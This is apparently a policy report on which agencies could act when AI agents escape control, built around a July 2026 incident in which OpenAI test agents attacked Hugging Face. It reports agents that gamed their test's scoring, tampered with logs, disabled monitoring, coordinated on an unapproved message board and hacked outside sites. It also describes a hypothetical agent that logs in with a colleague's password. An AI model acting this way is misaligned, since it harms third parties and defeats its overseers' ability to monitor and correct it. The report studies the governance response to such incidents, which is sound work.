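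In November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced outlines of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, disclose how they use AI to do AI research, and work with the government and outside researchers on safety. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. After the July incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

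| Measure | Who would lead | Binding on developers? | Relevance to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order, in force | NSA, Treasury and CISA | No | Measures hacking skill |
| AI as critical infrastructure | CISA | Not by itself | Protects AI systems from attackers |
| Cantwell-Rounds letters | CAISSI and NIST, with CISA helping defenders | Not by themselves | Would test for rule-breaking and set standards for agents |
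| SAFE AI Act | Companies write their own frameworks | Yes, with civil penalties | Depends on what the frameworks cover |

The SAFE AI Act has the same weakness as the EU's Code of Practice, because each company would write much of the rules it has to follow. But a published framework would at least let officials and outside researchers check the company's conduct against it, which the secret August framework doesn't.

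Some Republicans doubt that new laws are necessary. At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison first wanted to know where existing laws on hacking, fraud and theft fall short. He also warned that a regulation could take two or three years to write, and that the technology might be quite different by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, argued that so-called rogue AI incidents trace back to the people who designed the test environments, issued the passwords and set the objectives. The law can require those people to take reasonable care, he said, without new rules for the models.

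Chilson's approach, like the duty to prevent harm that the British committee suggested, would leave courts to decide what counts as careful testing, usually after the harm has occurred. CAISSI could write a standard for the courts to use. Burlison's concern about speed applies more to detailed technical rules than to a duty to report incidents or give testers access, because those duties depend little on how a model works. Democrats, who take control of the House in January, have promised investigations and new rules for AI companies.

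## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and who leads when control is lost

Many of these American proposals respond to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers store and share their work. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Several US agencies have a role when hackers attack a company, but none has clear authority to make a developer switch off its own agents.

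### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what outside investigators found about 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

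Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the agents were seeking information they needed for their task.

Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to *OpenAI* (Otto, 2026), a CyberScoop article on the company's report. That seems right, because a more secure test environment would have contained the agents but would not have stopped them from trying to cheat.

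The incident was also a loss of control, though an odd one, because OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing. The EU's Code of Practice does not make clear whether its definition covers such cases.

OpenAI had some warning. By Otto's account, the behaviour began on 8 May, and an internal team saw the message board that month and cut off internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged new activity, but the tests continued. OpenAI took the affected internal service offline when it failed on 4 July and resumed testing three days later. The company has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves a problem.

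Other developers have had similar incidents. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions four in which Anthropic's Claude hacked outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, and others involving Google's Gemini. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI didn't disclose this until outside researchers found out.

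### Who acted, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |
| 23 July | The White House confirms that it is monitoring the situation, and House members introduce two bills |
| 4 August | News of a letter from 15 state attorneys general telling OpenAI to preserve evidence |
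| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |
| Mid-September | The FBI director answers questions about AI hacking in Congress |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The companies handled most of the response in the first weeks. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By 24 September, the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude an accident like OpenAI's.

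State officials made the first formal demands. Their letter, led by Iowa, covered any other accounts or services the agents had used, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI was using it internally. This matters because product-safety law usually starts to apply when a company sells something, and the model that caused the damage was never on sale.

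Private organisations also carried out the most detailed outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But OpenAI had invited the investigators, and no law would have let them in otherwise.

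The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go deeper. They would ask, for example, whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Hugging Face needed to know how the agents got in, but finding out why they tried to would require access to OpenAI's training records.

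### How the US government divides the work

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016, names a lead agency for each part of the federal response to a cyber incident. Its definition of a cyber incident covers any event on a computer network that endangers systems or data, so it doesn't require a human attacker.

| Task | Lead | What it would mean in the July case |
|---|---|---|
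| Investigate and disrupt the threat | Justice Department, through the FBI | Investigate software running on OpenAI's computers |
| Help victims and protect others at risk | Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA | Help Hugging Face and warn other companies |
| Gather and share intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Check whether a foreign government was involved |

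The victim remains in charge of its own systems. If an incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a joint group to coordinate the response. An attack on one software company might not reach that level.

This division works well when the attacker is a criminal or a foreign spy, because nobody expects the attacker to help. In July, the company responsible for the attack was also best placed to stop it, and the directive has no separate role for such a company.

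Suppose that next time, someone discovers on a Saturday night that the agents are still running and have reached the servers of 40 companies. The developer wants to keep them running until Monday to study how they escaped. CISA could help the 40 companies and urge the developer to stop the agents, but it couldn't order the developer to do so. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize or disable the developer's machines, as it did in 2021 to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, and if no person intended the break-ins, the developer could argue that no crime occurred.

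The reporting law for critical infrastructure wouldn't help much either, because it covers only incidents on a company's own systems. Some of the 40 companies might have to report once CISA finishes its rule. The developer might have to report damage to its own network, if the final rule covers it, and in July the agents did also compromise a service inside OpenAI.

Disaster law mostly provides money and supplies. Under the Stafford Act, the president can declare an "emergency" whenever states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe. A "major disaster", which makes more aid available, has to be a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion. If AI agents shut down a power grid in winter, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could send generators and open shelters, but the act wouldn't let it shut down the agents.

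The government has once used another method, export controls, to get a model taken offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Export controls could therefore work quickly against a model with millions of users, but they would do much less against an internal model, because the developer's American staff could keep running it.

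### Hacking law and human intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they "would read like a criminal indictment". The comparison shows how serious the agents' actions were, but it also adds a person who knew what was happening, and prosecutors don't have one. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to this law as it stands.

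Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that once several companies' agents have hacked outsiders, developers will no longer be able to claim they didn't know this could happen. That argument would probably carry more weight in a civil negligence case than in a case under the act, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers isn't the same as knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. Even the act's provision on recklessly causing damage applies only if the access itself was intentional.

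In August, a court decided a related question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) explains that, on the facts of the case, the person using an AI agent, rather than the agent, accesses a website under the act. If other courts apply this to agents that nobody directed, they will have to decide who the user was. In the July incident, the obvious candidate is OpenAI, but prosecutors would still have to prove its intent. The lawyers also think it may matter whether the AI company's own computers contact the website, which could make the case a poor guide to the July incident.

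Congress could change the law to cover careless testing, and *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that it may need to act. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Under tort law in most states, the owner of a wild animal must generally pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. With a similar rule for AI agents, courts would not have to judge how good a developer's safeguards were, but developers would get less credit for improving them.

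### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided having to prove criminal intent by suing under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state is also seeking civil penalties.

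The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, deliberately removed safeguards for experiments, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised such tests. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

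OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. The other labs' incidents support its first point but also make it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court allowed nuisance claims against companies that had promoted lead paint, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law shouldn't regulate products. OpenAI could also argue that its agents attacked one company, not the public. Bonta's deception claim doesn't depend on whether nuisance law applies.

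If California wins, a judge could set the conditions for OpenAI's internal tests, which no US regulator has the power to do. The state could also ask for an emergency order in a case like the Saturday-night escape, though it would first have to learn about the escape.

### Who receives reports of AI incidents

MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents". According to *Media Monitor*, these are incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people, cause more than $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. California also counts a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

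California's rule on deception comes closest to covering the July incident, because the agents tried to tamper with logs. The rule applies only to deception that a model uses against its developer's controls or monitoring, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the rule covers the attempted log tampering. Anyone arguing that it does would also have to show that the behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe.

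| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US law on critical infrastructure, once the rule applies | CISA | 72 hours |

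California chose an office that plans for earthquakes and wildfires. The office is used to coordinating many agencies at short notice, but it can't order a company to stop using a model. The attorney general enforces the reporting law. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. New York's financial regulator already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, so it has more experience than California's office of questioning companies about their systems.

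The EU's threshold is lower. A "serious incident" under the AI Act can be a single death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the code, a company must send a first report within five days if its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The office that receives the report can restrict or recall the model. But it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the July attack, because these duties generally apply to models on the EU market and the main model was internal.

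Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify for reporting under the state laws. A lower threshold would bring in more unimportant reports, which a small office could struggle to read. But the events of May and June at OpenAI harmed few people and would have been the most useful to know about. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

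### NIST's plan to separate attacks from malfunctions

Two months before the incident, NIST started work on guidance for responding to AI emergencies, as the Trump administration had asked in its AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop on 14 May, proposes dividing incidents into two categories.

An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system, for instance by poisoning its data or stealing the model. NIST would update its existing advice on cyber incidents to cover these. An "AI-induced incident" is one in which an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. NIST would write new recommendations for these, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Its examples of malfunction include "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted.

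This includes misalignment in federal incident planning, although the slides don't use the word. It also means a single team wouldn't have to handle a chatbot that encourages self-harm as if it were a network intrusion.

In the July attack, OpenAI's software broke into infrastructure that Hugging Face runs for AI systems, which made it a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a malfunction for OpenAI. If each company had followed only the guidance for its own category, Hugging Face would have looked for stolen passwords and OpenAI for flaws in training, but each needed to know what the other had found. The two sets of guidance will therefore need a common procedure for incidents that involve a malfunction at one company and a cyberattack on another.

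Raunak and Cihon present the categories as proposals and ask whether existing guidance might be enough. Even if finalized, the categories would be advisory. Developers could use them to decide when to call the government, but only Congress or the president can decide which agency takes charge.

### Planning for a loss of control

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had pointed out some of these gaps a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that governments depend on developers to notice a loss of control, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain it.

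They recommend that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track large amounts of computing power. They also recommend that developers decide in advance when to escalate a problem, and practise doing so. The alert of 27 June supports this last recommendation, because OpenAI's monitoring tool worked but the tests went on. A rule such as "any unexplained contact with the internet stops all tests until a senior engineer approves a restart" would have taken the decision to continue away from people who wanted to finish the experiment.

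*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses in more detail what to do once an AI system has escaped. It considers only situations in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useless if control can't be regained, so Gruetzemacher recommends preparing infrastructure to prevent that situation. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

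For the extremely costly cases, the right response depends on whether the AI is deliberately resisting control. If it isn't, automatic "circuit-breakers" may be enough, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. An AI that resists would adapt, so people would need a planned series of stronger measures. The paper sets out three levels of severity:

| Class | If the AI resists control | If the loss of control is accidental |
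|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks and denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power | Shutdowns across several countries |

"Threat neutralisation" follows containment and means removing the AI before anyone relaxes the emergency measures. Otherwise a dormant copy might start up again when the network comes back.

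The July incident does not meet Gruetzemacher's definition, since OpenAI regained control without great cost. It would also have been hard to classify while it was happening. The paper lists unplanned coordination between agents as an example of accidental loss of control, but agents that tamper with logs look like adversaries. The paper does not cover detection and verification, although an official would need both to choose the right category.

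The distinction is still useful for deciding who should lead. A developer can install a circuit-breaker today without permission. Cutting off a region's electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so only a national government could reasonably authorise it. The government would need to know beforehand which minister or official may do so.

### Lead departments in the United Kingdom and China

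The UK names a lead government department for each kind of emergency, such as the health department for a pandemic. The lead department plans for the emergency, runs the national response and oversees the recovery. When an emergency is too big for one department, ministers meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee. The NCSC gives technical help in serious cyber incidents but doesn't take over other departments' work.

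The system works best when people can tell early what kind of emergency they face. If escaped agents first disrupted a few hospitals' appointment systems, the health department might lead the response and treat it as a computer failure. If the agents later interfered with payments and electricity, the technology department, the Treasury and the energy department could all claim the lead. COBR could quickly decide between them, but only after somebody had recognised that the problems were connected.

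Ministers can also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to supplies of energy, food or money. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could probably use them to shut down a data centre in the UK, but not one abroad.

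China included AI security risks in the national emergency plan it revised in February 2025, alongside threats such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels, with local governments handling the smaller ones and the central government taking charge of the largest. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main coordinator for cyber incidents. Since November 2025, its rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour.

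On paper, this establishes who leads more clearly than American law does, and Chinese regulators can already order companies to suspend online services. But naming AI in a plan doesn't show officials how to detect or contain an escaped agent, and one-hour deadlines help only if companies and local officials are willing to report bad news.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the United States a lead agency for this kind of emergency. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so they had started work before the incident became public.

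The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to turning off the whole system.

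The secretary would first have to determine that one of these had happened:

- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

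The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. A company that received an order could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request wouldn't suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. A company that ignored an order could be fined $20 million a day, so in 25 days the fines could equal a year's AI revenue for the smallest company covered.

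The last trigger is close to a definition of misalignment. The energy company's payments agent, which split invoices to avoid a manager's check, pursued a goal nobody intended, even though the company could have switched it off at any time. If the agent ran on a large enough model, the secretary could in theory call this a loss of control. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over split invoices, but developers could reasonably complain that they can't tell which mistakes they have to report.

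The bill may be too narrow in another respect. All four triggers apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July agents were being tested. The government could argue that this wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which might still cover the incident. The agents that disabled OpenAI's internal monitoring would be an easier case if they were doing ordinary work at the time.

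CISA, which is short of staff, may also find the job hard. The bill would give it 90 days to write the main rules, but the agency was still finishing its rule on infrastructure incidents more than four years after Congress ordered one. A shutdown could also do harm if hospitals or utilities depended on the model. The bill requires the secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules, and suggests measures such as switching to an earlier version. A company also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

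Supporters answer that the alternative is to have no such power. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. In the Saturday-night case, the bill would let an official order the developer to stop that night, unless the exception for testing applied.

In August, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), but it had not become law by early December. In July, six House members from both parties proposed another bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by Commerce-accredited auditors. Senator Mark Warner has proposed requiring developers to submit such models to the NSA before release. Both measures might catch dangerous models earlier,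 but neither would settle who leads when one escapes.

### A review board for cyber and AI incidents

In November, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

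The United States used to have a similar board for cyber incidents alone. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, bringing together officials and private experts to explain major incidents. In 2024 the board blamed Microsoft's "inadequate" security culture for a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

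That board had two weaknesses that a new one could easily share. It couldn't force companies to hand over evidence, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Both weaknesses would matter more with AI, because the evidence about why an agent misbehaved is mostly in the developer's training records, and many of the people able to interpret them work for rival developers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, avoids both problems because it can subpoena evidence and has its own full-time investigators.

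A review board wouldn't lead an emergency response, because it would start work afterwards. But it wouldn't need an invitation to do the root-cause investigations that METR wants. It could also examine both malfunctions and intrusions, so nobody would have to decide at the start which kind of incident had occurred.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Some Republicans are interested too, and they make up seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But the White House still opposes regulating AI, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

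## What the cases share, and where misaligned AI falls between mandates

The bills before Congress would give different agencies power over escaped AI agents, and each of those agencies now responds to a different kind of problem. A product-safety regulator usually responds to an injury or a defect, and a cybersecurity agency to a vulnerability or an attack. The newer AI testing centres look for dangerous capabilities. If an agent misbehaves in a way that involves none of these, there may be no agency responsible for dealing with it.

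### The ten cases compared

| Case | What triggers action | Who acts | Before or after sale | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk use, or a general-purpose model with systemic risk | National authorities or the AI Office | Both | Recall and fines |
| European AI standards | A request from the Commission | The standards committee JTC 21 | Before | None over products, though a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity |
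| National AI Act authorities | A complaint or suspected violation | One main authority, or several regulators | Mostly after | Recall |
| Machinery in the EU | A hazard, including one that tampering could cause | Notified bodies for some machines, then national authorities | Both | Refusing a certificate, or recall |
| Vehicles | A new model (EU) or a safety defect (US) | Approval authorities (EU) or NHTSA (US) | Both in the EU, mostly after in the US | Refusing approval (EU) or recall |
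| US medical devices | An application to sell, an injury or a vulnerability | The FDA, with help from CISA | Both | Refusing authorisation, or recall |
| AI toys and consumer products | A risk of injury, weak security or a misleading claim | CPSC and FTC (US), OPSS (UK), national authorities (EU) | Mostly after | Recall |
| UK guidance and testing | A vulnerability or a dangerous capability | NCSC and AI Security Institute | Both | Advice and voluntary tests |
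| US frontier models | Hacking ability | NSA, CISA and CAISSI | Before | Voluntary tests |
| OpenAI incident | An attack | The two companies, then state attorneys general | Neither, since the main model was never on sale | Subpoenas and lawsuits |

In most of these cases, the strongest powers depend on the sale of a product. The UK and the United States can't block a frontier model that does badly in their tests, but the EU's AI Office can order a recall.

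The FDA is the clearest example of one regulator handling both product safety and cybersecurity, since it can reject a device for poor accuracy or poor security. Italy's ACN and Britain's OPSS also handle both. Having one regulator avoids disputes over who is responsible, but the FDA's safety and security reviewers could still both miss that an X-ray tool relies on chest drains for its diagnoses.

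The EU has also linked two of its laws, so a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can be presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This doesn't help with behaviour that neither law covers.

In the UK, the NCSC advises and the AI Security Institute tests, but neither can give a developer orders. The American approach to frontier models is similar. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment focuses on internal controls and independent audits and sets no penalty for breaking it, although the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception.

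In the OpenAI incident, the US government had lead agencies for investigating the attack and for helping the victim, but none for making the developer stop.

### Why agencies overlap and leave gaps

These arrangements are common outside AI too. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes four ways Congress divides a problem among several agencies, and all four also occur with AI.

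| How agencies share the work | Freeman and Rossi's example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| They do essentially the same job | The Justice Department and the FTC enforce competition law | The NSA and CAISSI test models' hacking ability |
| They cover different products for the same purpose | The FDA regulates most food, and the Agriculture Department regulates meat and poultry | German regulators check the AI in the products they already inspect |
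| They have different missions but must cooperate | Park managers and border police work on the same land | The FDA and CISA deal with insecure medical devices |
| They must all agree | Several agencies approve a power line across federal land | Germany's Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement to act on a federal tax authority's AI |

American food regulation has the same division between safety and security. The FDA and the Agriculture Department set safety standards, while the Department of Homeland Security assesses the food supply's vulnerabilities and plans responses to threats. In 2008 federal auditors found that dividing food oversight among 15 agencies had made it inconsistent and poorly coordinated, and had wasted resources.

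Freeman and Rossi offer several reasons why lawmakers keep giving agencies overlapping authority. Congressional committees want a share of the work for the agencies they oversee. Lawmakers who disagree may compromise by giving power to two agencies with different priorities. Lawmakers may also want several kinds of expertise. Some overlaps are accidental, because new laws add duties without removing old ones.

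The AI cases fit these explanations fairly well. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants a bigger role for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wants developers to submit models to the NSA. Each senator may trust the agency they know best. Germany kept its existing inspectors mainly for their expertise. The conflict between the EU's Cybersecurity Act and its AI Act looks more like an accident.

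Overlap can be useful because one agency may catch what another misses. Freeman and Rossi give the example of a Coast Guard inspection that finds a safety problem on an oil rig after the main regulator has failed to enforce its rules. Similarly, CISA found the hidden connection in the Contec patient monitor after the FDA had authorised the device.

Gaps in oversight are more dangerous when agencies split a problem and none is responsible for all of it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators each supervised a different part of the financial industry, and some nonbank companies escaped supervision. In 2010 Congress created a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system but left most of the existing regulators in place.

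Freeman and Rossi generally prefer coordination to merging agencies. Governments already use most of their tools for AI:

- **Consultation** can be weak or strong. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency that ignores the advice of wildlife officials risks penalties and defeat in court. The NSA must consult CISA's director about which models need special handling, but it can ignore the advice.
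- **Agreements** divide tasks without changing anyone's legal powers. The FDA's 2018 agreement with the Department of Homeland Security helped in the Contec case, but it gave CISA no power over the manufacturer.
- **Joint rules** let agencies settle conflicts before companies have to comply. The Environmental Protection Agency and NHTSA wrote joint standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. The EU's approval process for driverless vehicles similarly covers faults, misjudgements and attacks together.
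- **A lead agency** takes responsibility for the whole task. In the EU, the authority that enforces the AI Act also enforces the Cyber Resilience Act for high-risk AI.
- **White House coordination** can settle disputes between agencies. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force could do this.

These tools work only if at least one agency has the necessary power, as the FDA did in the Contec case. Even if CISA and CAISI signed an agreement, they couldn't make a developer switch off its agents, because neither has that power and only Congress could grant it.

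### An agent that borrows a login

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to write its monthly sales report. The agent can't open one of the spreadsheets it needs, and the employee who can is on holiday. It finds her password in an old message, logs in under her name and copies the figures. The report is correct and on time. Nobody told the agent to use her account, and it hadn't been hacked. The company finds out three weeks later, when a technician notices that her account was used while she was away.

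This is misalignment because the company wanted the report only if the agent respected its access limits. The ten regimes would treat the case quite differently.

| Regime | What the login counts as | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing for the agent, but a risk to assess for its model | Sales reports aren't a high-risk use, but Article 55 may cover the underlying model |
| European AI standards | Nothing so far | The cybersecurity draft concerns malicious third parties, and the robustness standard has no public draft |
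| National AI Act authorities | Nothing | The login poses no clear risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| EU machinery rules | Nothing | The agent doesn't control a machine |
| Vehicle rules | Nothing | The agent doesn't control a vehicle |
| US medical device rules | Nothing | Sales software isn't a medical device |
| Consumer product rules | Nothing | Nobody was at risk of injury, and no consumer bought the agent |
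| UK guidance | A vulnerability | The 2026 guidance covers misaligned agents and excessive access, but companies don't have to follow it |
| US tests of frontier models | Nothing | The tests measure hacking ability, and the agent only typed in a real password |
| US incident response | An incident, but a minor one | The federal definition doesn't require a human attacker |

None of them clearly treats it as a fault.

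Small changes to the story would change these answers. If the agent worked for a civilian federal agency, using someone else's password would probably break security policy, and federal law counts such violations as incidents. The agency would report it to CISA, which could order other agencies to stop using the agent but couldn't order the developer to retrain it. If the spreadsheet contained customers' personal details, an insurer in the EU might have to report a data breach to its data-protection authority, regardless of why the agent opened the file.

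If the agent had instead ranked employees for promotion, which is a high-risk use, Article 15 would still not clearly apply, because the agent made no error in its task and no outsider tampered with it. The same login could still be a cybersecurity problem under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose broader definition Nolte and colleagues contrast with the AI Act's.

The clearest case is an agent that runs a robot arm and uses a technician's login to shorten the distance at which the arm stops for people. That would break the Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous changes to settings, whether the cause was a fault, an attack or something the agent had learned.

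### Laws that already name loss of control

Several regimes mention loss of control or misalignment directly, so the gap is only partial. The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. If the insurer's agent ran on a frontier model whose developer had signed the code, that developer should have considered whether the model tended to ignore access limits. Even without an attack or an injury, the AI Office could ask what the developer had found and, if the risk were serious enough, make the developer change the model.

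California's law on frontier models also names loss of control, but companies have to report it on that ground only if it kills or injures someone. Britain's proposed changes to its cybersecurity bill and the US AI Kill Switch Act would cover it too, but neither is law yet. NIST's planned guidance on malfunctions would be voluntary.

Most of these rules reasonably exclude small events, since a government office couldn't investigate every misused password. But an agent that takes a password to finish a sales report might do the same at a power company, where the consequences could be much worse. The thresholds therefore exclude many harmless cases from which regulators could learn. The EU's code partly avoids this problem by making developers look for dangerous tendencies before an incident happens, but it covers only the most powerful models on the EU market.

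### Misalignment as a product defect

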